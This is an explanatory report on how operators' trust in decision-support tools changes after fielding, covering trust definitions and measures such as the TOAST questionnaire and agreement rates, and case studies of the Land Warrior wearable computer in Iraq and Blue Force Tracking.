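# How operators come to trust decision-support tools once they are in use, in military and civilian work

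## What trust in a working tool means and how it is measured

Decision-support tools are devices and programs that give a person information, a warning or a recommendation for a decision. Operators, the people who use these tools on the job, often change their minds about them. A year after testing, an operator may depend on a tool they had disliked or ignore one they had praised.

Decision-support tools include map displays that soldiers wear, alerts that warn nurses of sepsis, risk scores for judges and software that proposes targets. Unlike these, the F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision avoidance system acts by itself, taking the controls when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. A tool is fielded when an organisation issues it to working units or staff for real tasks, either after testing or alongside it. Opinions can change considerably after fielding, as they did with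 Land Warrior, a wearable computer that American infantry took to Iraq.

### Trust and reliance

Researchers have defined trust as an expectation, a willingness or a behaviour. *Trust in automation*, an influential review by Lee and See (2004), treats it as an attitude, the expectation that a machine will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. The most widely used definition in research on organisations, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), is a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) applies that idea to technology. The two definitions can be combined to describe trust in a working tool as an operator's willingness to be vulnerable to the tool's errors in the belief that it will help.

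Reliance means acting on the tool's output, whatever the operator feels about it. Lee and See describe several steps between trust, which is an attitude, and reliance. Beliefs about the tool shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the tool, and the operator may or may not act on that intention. Workload, perceived risk, the effort of switching the tool on and the operator's confidence in doing the job alone also affect the intention. Even an operator who fully intends to use a trusted tool may run out of time to set it up.

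People use tools they distrust when a commander orders it or when there is no other way to get the work done. Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, add that operators also do so when they are bored, or when the task is too strenuous to do alone and they will accept any help. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students who thought aloud trusted AI systems less than human experts but relied on the AI systems more, partly because asking a person has social drawbacks that asking a machine does not.

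The opposite happens too. Lee and See cite an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people were more likely to neglect an automated aid than a human one, although they said they preferred the automated one.

Trust ratings match behaviour much more closely in some studies than in others. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites one study that found a strong relationship and several in which ratings and behaviour diverged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between people's trust ratings and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation, so the ratings accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. The same paper reports negative correlations within separate experimental conditions, which are hard to reconcile with the overall figure and don't support using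 ratings as a substitute for measuring use.

An organisation should want calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how well the tool performs in the situation at hand, rather than simply more trust or more reliance. A tool may be excellent by day and poor at night. Lee and See therefore argue that operators should not only have the right overall level of trust but also distinguish between a tool's functions and adjust their trust when conditions change.

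Mismatches show up as two kinds of error:

- Over-reliance is following the tool when it is wrong. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. A common cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.
- Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring the tool when it is right. Some paper-mill operators refused to use automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit. Here the usual suspect is algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgment.

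### What trust rests on

Lee and See group the grounds for trust into performance, process and purpose. For a sepsis alert, performance is how often its warnings on a given ward have turned out to be right. Process is how the alert works. A nurse who knows which vital signs trigger it, and finds that choice sensible, has a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on its past accuracy. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the hospital is using it for that.

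Operators can have faith in a tool's designers before they have seen how it performs. In an experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of what an automatic controller was for began with high trust in its purpose. Lee and See conclude that trust develops from whatever information is available at the time, in no fixed order. They also think that trust based on several grounds survives a period of poor performance better than trust based on only one.

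The other standard framework explains where differences in trust come from. In 2015 Hoff and Bashir reviewed 127 studies of people working with automated systems and divided trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's general readiness to trust machines, which varies with factors such as age and culture. Situational trust depends on the task, the system and the circumstances. Learned trust comes from experience with the particular system. Pak et al. (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considered this framework the most detailed account of how a technology's field of use might affect people's trust in it.

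Disposition is a poor guide to who will misuse a tool. Lee and See report a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of its failures in one condition, while low scorers caught 18.7 percent, the reverse of what the scale would suggest. Disposition matters most at the start, when operators have little else to go on, and less as they gain experience. Learned trust is the layer that changes once a tool is in use, and an opinion from the first day of a trial may reflect hardly any of it.

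### Questionnaires

Most researchers measure trust by asking users about it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty measures in the literature, about half of them some form of self-report. The most common was a scale that researchers had made up for their own study, often with a single item on how much the person trusts the system, which makes studies hard to compare. The most popular published questionnaire is a twelve-item checklist that Jian and colleagues produced in 2000. Later work found that its answers lean positive and that it is less sensitive than some alternatives. The expert review in HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) raises a more basic problem, which is that the developers tested single words but did not report how they turned them into the statements in the finished scale.

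The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that does research for the Pentagon, developed a questionnaire for US defence testing called the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Operators rate nine statements from 1 to 7. Four concern their understanding of the system: what it should do, its limitations, its capabilities and how it carries out tasks. The other five concern its performance: whether it helps operators reach their goals, performs consistently, performs as it should, rarely surprises them, and gives information they are comfortable relying on.

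These are sensible questions, but most are about reasons to trust a tool rather than trust itself. Kohn and colleagues class TOAST as a measure of how trustworthy a system seems, which is different from willingness to depend on it. An operator who knows exactly how and when a bad tool fails could score high on four of TOAST's nine items.

Porter and Fealing tested whether TOAST scores are related to people's actual choices. They recruited 294 people online to sort bullets from empty casings, either by hand or by leaving the job to an automated helper. The helper was right 90 percent of the time for some participants and 60 percent for others. In the final phase, participants chose whether to hand over the sorting for four items at a time, and the penalty for each mistake ranged from 1 to 100 points. Porter and Fealing measured reliance by how a person's choices changed as the penalty rose.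 The correlation between this measure and the final TOAST score was −0.03, which is practically zero.

A pilot's answers may still be useful despite this result. The participants were earning a dollar or two in a factory game, and Porter and Fealing suspect that the random order of the penalties made their measure of reliance less precise. But they had expected a correlation, and a test office should have better evidence than this before forecasting use from TOAST scores.

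In *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, who work for the US Army, judged the general questionnaires too broad for armed drones and robots in battle and began writing their own. They collected surveys, focus-group discussions and recordings from 114 soldiers at six events, ranging from a table-top exercise to live fire. When they analysed how the answers to their questionnaire clustered, one of the four clusters made little sense, and they concluded that this version might not be a clear measure of trust. They partly blamed confusing questions, including some that combined two questions in one.

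A questionnaire interrupts the work if it is given during a task and relies on the operator's memory if it is given afterwards. A single score at the end of a long exercise also does not show how trust changed during it.

### Interviews and logs

Interviews can bring out the reasons for an operator's trust or distrust, which questionnaire scores can't. Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about the F-16's collision-avoidance system, for between 20 minutes and an hour each, drawing on an earlier online survey to choose their questions. The pilots' chief worry was the nuisance alert, a warning or intervention that the operator considers needless or too early. A questionnaire without an item about it would have missed this worry. However, the results are qualitative and come from a small, unusual group, since test pilots have far more experience of a new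 system than the squadron pilots who get it next. Their answers are also still self-reports.

Logs record how often operators open a tool, follow its advice, or enter an override (a recorded decision to go against its recommendation). Logging doesn't interrupt anybody, and it captures every case. But Kohn and colleagues warn against treating these records as a measure of trust. Busy people may follow a machine's advice because they have no attention to spare, and people facing high risk tend to rely on themselves. Checking a tool's output usually suggests distrust, but some operators check more when they have too little to do. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* points out more generally that two people can both choose to rely on a machine when only one of them thinks it trustworthy, and the log will show the same choice for both.

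### Why agreement alone says little

Logs are often summarized as a rate of agreement, the share of recommendations that operators accept. Suppose a tool gives 100 recommendations, 90 right and 10 wrong, and two operators each accept 90 of the 100. Each decision has only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong recommendation produces the right decision.

| | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
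| Right recommendations accepted | 88 of 90 | 80 of 90 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Overall agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Over-reliance (wrong ones accepted ÷ all wrong ones) | 20% | 100% |
| Under-reliance (right ones rejected ÷ all right ones) | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Correct final decisions | 96 | 80 |

Each operator has ten overrides in the log. Operator A overrode the tool eight times when it was wrong and scored higher than the 90 it would have scored alone. Operator B overrode good advice all ten times, followed every error, and scored lower than the tool would have alone.

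With over-reliance *o* and under-reliance *u* written as fractions, the agreement rate for this tool is 0.9(1 − *u*) + 0.1*o*. This equals 0.9 whenever *u* = *o*/9, which is possible for every value of *o* from 0 to 1. An operator with perfect judgment and one who accepts every wrong recommendation can therefore both have an agreement rate of 90 percent. The more accurate the tool, the more the agreement rate depends on how operators respond to its correct recommendations. The over-reliance rate is based on only ten cases here, so a single decision changes it by ten percentage points.

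*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 57 participants checked 20 alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones, using a tool that was right on 14 and wrong on six. One group saw explanations on a dashboard, another could question a chatbot, and a third got the tool's verdict without an explanation. Trust ratings were almost the same for the chatbot and the dashboard (4.23 and 4.20), and so were rates of agreement with the tool (0.89 and 0.86). But when participants had started with the right answer and the tool contradicted them, the dashboard group kept their answer at a rate of 0.29 and the chatbot group at 0.11, compared with 0.57 for the group with no explanation. The chatbot group got 71 percent of its decisions right, while accepting the tool's verdict every time would have scored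 70 percent. The groups were small and results varied widely within them, so the exact gap between the two interfaces is uncertain, but it did not show up in either the trust ratings or the agreement rates.

Nguyen and colleagues could measure resistance because they recorded each person's judgment before showing the advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, found this two-step design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. Without it, nobody can tell whether an operator followed a wrong recommendation or had already made the same mistake alone. Tools that show their advice at once leave no record of that first judgment, so their logs are weaker evidence of resistance than laboratory data. The laboratory data are also limited, because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, many of them on tasks unrelated to their expertise.

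The calculation also requires someone to establish which recommendations were right. This is feasible, at least in principle, when software has identified a vehicle as hostile. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026) argues that it is not feasible for software that drafts plans or predicts an enemy's intentions. The outcome of a plan doesn't establish whether it was right, since the best plan available may still fail and one that rested on a coincidence in the data may succeed. Over-reliance on such tools is still a danger, but there may be no count of wrong recommendations to divide by.

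## The Land Warrior wearable computer in Iraq

Land Warrior gave an infantryman on foot the kind of digital map that the US Army had already installed in its vehicles. He wore a small computer, a radio and a satellite-navigation receiver on his body armour, with cables running to a display on his helmet. When he swung the display in front of one eye, it looked like a 17-inch monitor showing a map or satellite image, with an icon for everyone else wearing the system. He could mark enemy positions on the shared map, send short text messages, listen to three radio channels at once and call a medic by pressing a button. His rifle had a laser for locating targets and a video sight that sent its picture to the helmet display, so he could aim round a corner while exposing only his hands and arms.

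The Land Warrior set weighed about 16 pounds in 2006, when the Army issued it to the 4th Battalion, 9th Infantry Regiment, a newly formed unit at Fort Lewis, Washington, whose soldiers call themselves the Manchus. They disliked it, and their complaints that summer helped to end the programme. By the autumn, however, their commander was asking to take it to war, and the battalion used it in Iraq for 15 months. Trust grew partly with experience, but the device had also changed since the soldiers complained about it, and by the time they came to rely on it, most of them no longer had to carry it.

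### From first issue to Iraq

Two Army majors, Clifton and Copeland (2008), compiled the fullest account, *The Land Warrior Soldier System*, from interviews and official papers. The Army approved the project in 1993 but 13 years later had still not put any version into regular use. In spring 2006 it equipped the whole battalion, including privates, and training ended in June.

Each company got only two weeks of training, the first on the technology and the second in the field, and some of the instructors were temporary hires who didn't know the system well enough to teach soldiers how to fight with it. After that the companies were largely on their own. Their leaders were preparing for war and spent the summer on shooting and close-quarters drills, which gave soldiers little reason to look at a digital map. The product manager, the officer in charge of developing Land Warrior, had only one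 or two people at Fort Lewis to promote its use.

In July he held a demonstration for senior officials, timed to influence the Army's next budget. It went badly. Soldiers from the scout platoon told the visitors that the system was too heavy, took up too much room on their vests and had too many cables. They also disliked the rifle sight and found the communications unreliable. By Clifton and Copeland's account, confidence across the battalion was lowest in August, as the companies went to their first large exercise.

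The recovery was quick. Bravo Company took part in an official user test in September and October, with encouraging early results. Soldiers from Charlie Company praised the system at a second demonstration (Clifton and Copeland date it to late September in one chapter and October in another). The battalion's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Bill Prior, announced that he wanted it in Iraq.

The Army cancelled the programme almost at once. Clifton and Copeland date the decision to November 2006 and blame it largely on the impression officials took from the July demonstration, on top of years of delay and rising cost. The officials acted on what soldiers had told them in July, although the battalion's commander had since told them the opposite. The Army still let Prior take the equipment, and the product manager supported it with the rest of the test budget. The battalion left in spring 2007 and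 came home in June 2008.

### How the equipment and its use changed

In August 2006 the product manager began placing retired senior sergeants, whom he called unit system integrators, in the companies and at battalion headquarters. They knew both the equipment and infantry work. They sat in on training meetings, suggested exercises in which the system would be useful, went into the field with the soldiers and reported complaints directly to him. He also tried to match each integrator's personality to that of the leaders they would work with.

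This didn't work everywhere. Some integrators came to side with the sceptics in their companies and made matters worse. The product manager therefore concentrated on Bravo Company and hoped the others would follow.

The integrators also ran the "Top-Ten" process, which turned complaints into changes:

1. Soldiers told an integrator what was wrong with the equipment or missing from it.
2. The product manager and the battalion's leaders ranked the requests, weighing how much soldiers wanted each change against its cost and the time it would take.
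3. Engineers at General Dynamics, the manufacturer, worked on the requests at the top of the list. They looked first for changes that they could finish within a day or a week.
4. The soldiers tried the altered equipment, and their reactions went into the next list.

The feedback loop grew longer in Iraq. The product manager emailed the list to the engineers in Arizona, and every three months integrators flew back to explain what the soldiers meant. He paid only for changes that could reach the battalion before it went home. The programme's cancellation helped, because few people were still supervising it. Clifton and Copeland say that changes which would normally have taken months or years took weeks.

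The product manager also looked for soldiers whom the others listened to, whether or not they held a senior post, and tried to win them over first. These "points of light", as he called them, saw some value in the system but disliked its layout. When they asked for changes and got them, other soldiers started bringing ideas as well.

One of those ideas, the "digital chem light", became the most popular feature. Noah Shachtman spent a week with the battalion for *Wired*, and his September 2007 article, *Soldier of the Future Gets His Gear On*, credits a Manchu soldier with suggesting it. A chem light is a glowing plastic stick that soldiers use as a marker. The digital version is a green light that a soldier places on the shared map, usually to show that his group has searched a house. The feature did not exist a year before Shachtman's visit.

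By contrast, the battalion largely abandoned the rifle sight because it was cumbersome and slow. An Army office at Fort Benning, Georgia, represents soldiers' needs during a system's development, and it had for years promoted Land Warrior partly as a way to shoot round corners using the sight. Colonel Jim Riley, who headed the office by 2008, told Clifton and Copeland that this emphasis had almost led the Army to lose the entire programme.

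Prior also changed who wore the system. From autumn 2006 he wanted it only for team leaders (who command about four soldiers) and those above them. He told Shachtman that this "helped morale a lot". Leaders need to know where everyone is and where to go next, but for a private guarding a street or climbing through a window, the system is mostly extra weight.

Soldiers made some of the improvements themselves. In SoldierMod's *Land Warrior*, Staff Sergeant Matt Dodge describes returning from a two-week operation in Baquba and spending twelve hours with another sergeant working out a better way to wear the equipment. They built a plate from cardboard, tape and zip-ties to go under the body armour, and rerouted the cables so they no longer hung loose. The programme then adopted the idea. The plate moved the weight to the back, where it balanced the load on a soldier's chest, and freed space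 for the explosive charges and smoke grenades Dodge needed for his job.

The system also lost weight, but it is hard to say how much or when:

- For 1998, Clifton and Copeland give 34 pounds.
- For 2007, before the deployment, they give 15.8 pounds. Because the system replaced a separate navigation receiver, binoculars and some batteries, they put the net addition to a soldier's load at about 9 pounds.
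- In September 2007, Shachtman reported that the set had gone from 16 pounds to a little more than 10.
- In the battalion's seventh month of deployment, a Military.com reporter who signs himself Christian wrote of soldiers "hefting that extra 17 pounds".
- Dodge, looking back after the deployment, gave 10.2 pounds.
- For a squad leader's version in 2009, Rosen and Walsh (2011), in *The Nett Warrior System*, a study of the successor programme, give 9.94 pounds.

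Clifton and Copeland describe a cut to 10.4 pounds as a plan for the next generation of the equipment, but Shachtman and Dodge report that soldiers in Iraq already carried sets of about that weight. The accounts may differ because some soldiers had older sets or more parts than others. By Clifton and Copeland's figures, soldiers also carried roughly 80 pounds of other fighting equipment.

### What soldiers did with it in Iraq

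Shachtman watched a company commander, Captain Jack Moore, follow the search of the town of Tarmiyah through his eyepiece. Blue icons marked his platoons. A red dot appeared where one platoon had found two home-made bombs, so the others could avoid them. Green chem lights appeared house by house, which kept different groups from kicking down the same doors.

Soldiers also found uses beyond searching houses. During helicopter assaults near Baquba, troops regularly landed a quarter or half a kilometre from their objective and used the chem lights to converge on the right place. When about ten Iraqis attacked a team of five, Captain Aaron Miller, two kilometres away, could respond at once because he already knew the team's position, and the five didn't have to stop and describe it over the radio.

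Dodge used Land Warrior on night raids in towns he had never seen, and followed an icon straight to the target house. "We never missed a house," he said. A misplaced icon could have sent him through the wrong door, so his reliance on it is much stronger evidence of trust than a favourable answer on a form. Clifton and Copeland also quote a member of the battalion who called Land Warrior the "one piece of equipment that we won't leave the FOB [forward operating base] without".

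Shachtman met a sergeant, Sam Lee, whose system had frozen and showed him a few hundred metres from his actual position. Such an error is much easier to notice on a familiar road than at night in a strange town. The surveys from Iraq covered how much the system helped, but no published account records how often its map was wrong, so it is impossible to tell whether the soldiers' trust matched the map's accuracy or whether any of them relied on the map too much.

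The system was also of little use to a soldier whose comrades had not switched theirs on. At the end of a night of searches, Lieutenant Michael Bennett lost track of half his platoon, which was only a few blocks away. It took an hour to find them because nobody was using Land Warrior.

Soldiers' opinions stayed divided. Miller believed in connecting soldiers to a network and was willing to be a guinea pig, but he complained about the weight and said his mobile phone did much the same at home. Sergeant First Class Benjamin Mulkey would have been happy with a five-pound set but thought the actual one was "not worth the weight". Shachtman reported only that "a bunch of" the soldiers were warming to it.

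By the time Christian reported from Baquba, on soldiers in their seventh month in Iraq, some of the enthusiasm for Land Warrior had faded. The battalion's operations officer still valued the system because it got soldiers to the right spot faster and with less confusion. It was most useful on planned raids, but the battalion's work had changed, and the soldiers in Baquba now spent their days calling on residents to ask about electricity, water and rubbish collection. One of them called Land Warrior "a 17-pound GPS unit" and said that they didn't use half of its functions. A soldier in this position may trust the map completely and still see no reason to carry the system that day.

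### Leaders and other soldiers

During the assessment at Fort Lewis, researchers gave soldiers questionnaires, and Copeland published some of the results in *Infantry* magazine in 2007. Leaders were consistently more positive than the soldiers under them:

| Share answering "better" or "much better" with Land Warrior | Leaders | Other soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding where other members of the unit were | 66% | 48% |
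| Avoiding situations in which soldiers might fire on their own side | 38% | 26% |

About 60 percent of leaders also said they could monitor their own unit and its neighbours better, but 62 percent of the soldiers surveyed said the system made it harder to move under fire. The article does not give the number of respondents. The questions measure usefulness, which is a reason for trust, rather than trust itself.

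The gap matters because Prior took the system away from the less enthusiastic group, which could raise approval among users without anyone changing their mind. If a squad's three leaders and six other members answered the first question at the rates in the table, and everybody wore Land Warrior, the share of wearers with a favourable answer would be (3 × 66 + 6 × 48) ÷ 9, or 54 percent. If only the leaders wore it, the share would be 66 percent, which is 12 points higher.

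In March 2005, before the battalion received any sets, all nine members of a squad that had compared Land Warrior with standard equipment said that only leaders, from team leader up to platoon leader, should have it. A study that June came to the same conclusion, but added that every soldier should at least have a radio. The Army issued the system to everyone anyway. The Army Rangers, who tried an earlier version in 2003, had found little use for the weapon components. Both early opinions held up very well, as did the complaint about weight. But soldiers' opinion of the map and the network improved. These are the parts of the system whose value depends most on practice and on other people using them.

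The surveys from Iraq are small and come mostly from people with reasons to like the system. In November 2007, 17 soldiers answered questions about it, all of them between assistant team leader and platoon leader:

- Sixteen said that they could monitor the location of their own unit's members better or much better, and 14 of these chose "much better".
- Twelve said the same about the enemy, and five saw no difference. This makes sense, since the system tracks its wearers automatically but shows an enemy only after somebody has reported one.
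- Fifteen would issue it to team leaders and above, and two to every soldier.

In January 2008, eight people at battalion headquarters rated whether the system had made the battalion more or less effective, on a scale from 1 to 5. Seven gave it 4 and one gave it 5. Prior, who had asked for the system, was one of the eight. Their comments included requests for better connections, longer range and less dependence on contractors.

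The Army Test and Evaluation Command surveyed the battalion in May 2008, on its return. That survey would be better evidence, but Clifton and Copeland reproduce only preliminary, "sanitized" results from it, and the Army restricted the final report of its wider assessment to the Defense Department and its contractors. The best public figures on opinion were therefore collected before the deployment or from a couple of dozen people during it.

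### Earlier trials

The Manchus were not the first soldiers to judge Land Warrior. Clifton and Copeland describe a run of trials with very different verdicts:

| Date | Soldiers | Device | Preparation | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | A platoon of 45 from the 82nd Airborne Division | Early prototype | Several weeks of training | Favourable |
| Late 2002 | Soldiers from the 82nd Airborne | Block I, the first version meant for issue | Adequate, according to the product manager | Unreliable |
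| January 2003 | 75th Ranger Regiment | Block I | Disputed | Unsatisfactory |
| Autumn 2004 | One squad at Fort Benning | Block II, a redesign by a new manufacturer | Training on the device and on tactics for it | Favourable |
| August 2005 | 10th Mountain Division | A sister device | One officer sent in advance | Unsuitable |
| Autumn 2006 | Bravo Company of the Manchus | Block II with soldiers' changes | Training, integrators and repeated fixes | Favourable |

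The Rangers' trial is the most disputed. Chris Augustine, who worked in the user-representative office at the time and later managed the integrators at Fort Lewis, told Clifton and Copeland that the Rangers had little training and carried out their standard missions without adapting them. He compared it to bringing a hundred tanks to a division in the 1930s, showing the soldiers how to start and refuel them, and leaving. Lieutenant Colonel Dave Gallop, then the product manager, said the Rangers were properly trained. Augustine also thought Jamie Moran, the general in charge of soldier equipment, wanted Land Warrior to fail so that a rival device could replace it. Moran said he was impartial.

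Whoever is right about the training, Block I was a poor device. Soldiers from the 82nd Airborne had found the same lack of reliability a few weeks earlier, and Army testers concluded that its capabilities were not ready and probably never would be. It also could not connect to the Army's tactical network, which was a large part of its purpose. The Rangers were right to distrust Block I, but their verdict was a poor guide to the system that the Manchus took to Iraq four years later.

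The 10th Mountain Division tried the rival device, the Dismounted Battle Command System, a cheaper tablet for leaders with similar map and communication functions. The soldiers found it too heavy and inconvenient, and it added to their workload. But they were an odd choice for the trial, because they had no digital maps in their vehicles and lacked the communications equipment that the tablet needed. Staff at General Dynamics, which also made this device, blamed the programme office for setting the design and refusing to compromise on it.

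Preparation probably mattered a good deal to the verdicts in the table, and Clifton and Copeland lean towards the view that it decided them. The table doesn't prove this, because the well-prepared trials were also the ones in which Land Warrior's advocates were most involved, and the devices differed from one trial to the next. No trial gave the same version to two similar groups of soldiers and prepared only one of them.

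### The confidence curve and the independent evidence

Clifton and Copeland graph the battalion's confidence through 2006 in a "unit confidence curve". Confidence starts fairly high during training, when advocates tell soldiers what the system could do. It falls through the summer as soldiers struggle to fit the system into their work, then rises from August as the integrators and the first fixes arrive.

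Clifton and Copeland present the curve as a picture of how confidence tends to move when a unit receives a revolutionary and unproven device. They credit it to Ted Qualls, an officer in the user-representative office, and name no survey or other measurement behind it. It is better read as an insider's sketch of what happened than as data, and it is not a reliable source of numbers or dates.

Many of the other witnesses were insiders too. Copeland had just served in the user-representative office and next worked in the programme to build Land Warrior's successor. Much of the evidence that the integrators succeeded comes from Augustine, who managed them, and from Lieutenant Colonel Brian Cummings, the product manager who introduced them. The user-representative office led the assessment at Fort Lewis while running what Clifton and Copeland call an "information operations campaign" to spread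 word of the system's success. The account may still be true, and Clifton and Copeland report plenty that embarrasses the programme, but these people had reasons to remember a low point followed by a rescue.

There are also problems with the comparison between summer and autumn:

- The scout platoon complained in July, and Charlie Company gave the praise at the second demonstration. These were different soldiers, so the two events can't show that anybody changed their mind.
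- Bravo Company, which took the official user test, was the company on which the product manager had concentrated his efforts. Its results may have been better than the rest of the battalion would have produced.
- The soldiers had received new, heavier body armour at the same time as Land Warrior, and at first they treated the two as a single burden. Some of their early anger belonged to the armour.

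Before the battalion left for Iraq, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judged in *Land Warrior System*, an assessment for Congress, that Land Warrior was "on track" to be effective and suitable for use in the field. He expected it to help the battalion by giving soldiers a better picture of their surroundings and making command easier. He wanted the Army first to get security approval for the communications and to give soldiers a way to remove the system immediately if the battery caught fire. He also found that, on the evidence so far, soldiers with Land Warrior were as likely to survive as soldiers without it, although Copeland's article had claimed that aiming round corners could cut a soldier's exposure to enemy fire by up to 82 percent.

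This assessment helps explain why the soldiers changed their minds. On one reading, they disliked the device because it was awkward and came to like it once it was improved. Combat was not needed to reveal its merits, since testers had already seen them. But the improvements may not fully explain the change, because the Army's assessment at Fort Lewis rated the system as highly reliable while soldiers believed it was unreliable. The assessors suspected that poor training and too much dependence on contractors had given soldiers this impression. If they were right, part of the early distrust was a mistake that better training could have prevented, and soldiers came to trust the system partly through experience with it, as well as because of the fixes.

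In September 2007 a second Stryker brigade, the 5th Brigade of the 2nd Infantry Division, formally asked for Land Warrior after following the Manchus' results, and it received funding in May 2008. The request is informative because the brigade's commander had not spent years promoting the system, but he was relying on reports from a battalion that had unusual help. The product manager had sent a support team of about 20 people to Iraq, with an integrator and technicians for each company. A unit with ordinary support might have had a worse experience with the system.

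Nobody set up a comparison with a similar battalion doing similar work in Iraq without Land Warrior. Rosen and Walsh come closest, charting the number of "high value individuals" (wanted insurgents) that each battalion captured and the share captured by units with Land Warrior. Captures are at least an outcome rather than an opinion, but they depend heavily on how many wanted men are in a battalion's area, how good its intelligence is and how often it is ordered to go after them. A battalion that spends its days on raids will capture more people than one that spends them asking about the water supply, with or without Land Warrior.

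## Two other soldier displays: Blue Force Tracking and the IVAS headset

The battalion that complained about Land Warrior in 2006 was relying on it in Iraq a year later. Two other US Army displays suggest that soldiers don't always come to rely on equipment they dislike at first. At least some sceptics of Blue Force Tracking, a map screen for vehicles, changed their minds during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset that lays digital images over the wearer's view, did worse than existing equipment in testing, and almost 10,000 of the headsets are now in storage.

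### Blue Force Tracking before the invasion

The original system is called Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below, or FBCB2. A computer in each vehicle gets the vehicle's position from satellite navigation and sends it to the other vehicles over a ground radio network. Every screen shows a map with a blue icon for each friendly vehicle that has the system, and crews can send each other text messages. Blue Force Tracking is the version that sends this information by satellite instead.

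In August 1998 the Army tested FBCB2 at Fort Hood, Texas, with a battalion task force that had 232 sets and faced an opposing force. The Pentagon's testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), found that the positions of friendly vehicles were generally accurate and timely. But many computers failed in the heat because they had been carelessly assembled, and the software lacked several critical functions. A later test on a larger network gave similar results, though the quality of the position messages fell somewhat. In 2000 DOT&E still called the Army's digital systems "immature".

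The Army planned a full operational test for 2003 but cancelled it when the test unit went to war. The invasion force also used a different system from the one tested earlier. According to DOT&E, the Army installed the satellite version in two American divisions, a Marine force and a British division, with far fewer sets per division than the 4th Infantry Division had of FBCB2. The satellite version was meant to let higher headquarters follow friendly units on a map.

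Conatser and Grizio (2005), in *Force XXI Battle Command Brigade and Below-Blue Force Tracking (FBCB2-BFT)*, report that the Army developed, built and issued the satellite version, and trained soldiers on it, in the 12 months before the ground invasion of 21 March 2003. They count "user acceptance" among four conditions for this success, by which they mean that the office representing users was willing to take a temporary solution while engineers kept working on it. That is not evidence that the soldiers wanted it.

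### Doubts in Kuwait and a sandstorm in Iraq

At least one group of soldiers did not want Blue Force Tracking. In *Army's blue-force tracking technology was a tough sell*, Tiron reports on a conference talk by Major Jonas Vogelhut, who led the team that installed the sets in the 3rd Infantry Division and trained its soldiers. An officer from the division's 2nd Brigade told Vogelhut that his troops were comfortable with their own maps and that the system would only help senior commanders micromanage them. "We are going to hate it," the officer said, but added that they would use it anyway.

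The fear of micromanagement was reasonable, given what DOT&E wrote about the system's purpose. Better performance couldn't relieve it, because a more accurate map makes micromanagement easier.

Vogelhut's team stayed with the division in Kuwait and then in Iraq, keeping in the background while soldiers learned by using the system. Soon, he said, "we went from being a nuisance to something they liked".

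The best account of a change of mind comes from Lieutenant Colonel John Charlton, who commanded a battalion in the same division. He described it in "Digital Battle Command: Baptism by Fire", in the military magazine ARMOR (2003), and Nextgov's *Blue Force Tracking gains ground* (2004) also covers it. Two days before the war, he and his crew were cutting up laminated maps and pasting them inside their Bradley armoured vehicle. They had received only quick training on the computer and didn't feel confident with it, so they crossed into Iraq without using it. Four days into the fighting, in a sandstorm, they began to steer by the screen. Charlton said that being forced to rely on it had completed his conversion, and that he "never used another paper map product for the rest of the war".

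Nextgov states that the crew had left the system switched off until then. But Charlton said the screen had been tracking his position accurately "the whole time", which suggests that it was running and he was ignoring it. If so, this is a clear case of under-reliance, because he was looking at paper while a screen attached to his door showed his correct position.

The sandstorm left Charlton no alternative to the screen, so he relied on it first and came to trust it afterwards, though neither the device nor his training had improved. By contrast, engineers had changed Land Warrior considerably before soldiers accepted it.

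Still, the evidence of early distrust is limited, mainly to one commander's story and one official's memory of what another officer told him. Both men spoke about the same division, after the system had become a success, and Vogelhut worked for the office that managed it. A commander who ignored his screen throughout the war would have had little reason to write an article about it. Neither account shows how many crews doubted the system at first, or how many continued to doubt it.

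Broader evidence supports the later enthusiasm. In place of the cancelled test, the Army and DOT&E sent a team to Iraq and Afghanistan to survey and interview users. DOT&E reported that commanders had found it invaluable to know where units were. *On Point II*, the Army's history of the period after the invasion, counts the new command systems among the Army's successes and reports that commanders from battalion to corps level credited them. Colonel Nick Justice, who oversaw the introduction of Blue Force Tracking, told Nextgov that commanders and troops used to spend 80 percent of the time asking where the others were, and that he rarely heard the question in Iraq. He also said that the micromanagement never happened. But the Army had sent Justice to promote the system to the troops, his 80 percent is surely a figure of speech, and a colonel is not the best witness on whether senior officers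 interfered too much.

By then the soldiers' main complaint, according to Vogelhut, was that there were too few sets. Companies had them but platoons didn't, so crews still had to look outside to find their neighbours. If one vehicle in five had a set, a commander with one would see only a fifth of the friendly vehicles on the map, and the two crews could see each other on screen in only about one pair of vehicles in 25. Friendly vehicles could therefore be in places that looked empty on the map. Training can warn crews about this, but only more sets can make the missing vehicles appear.

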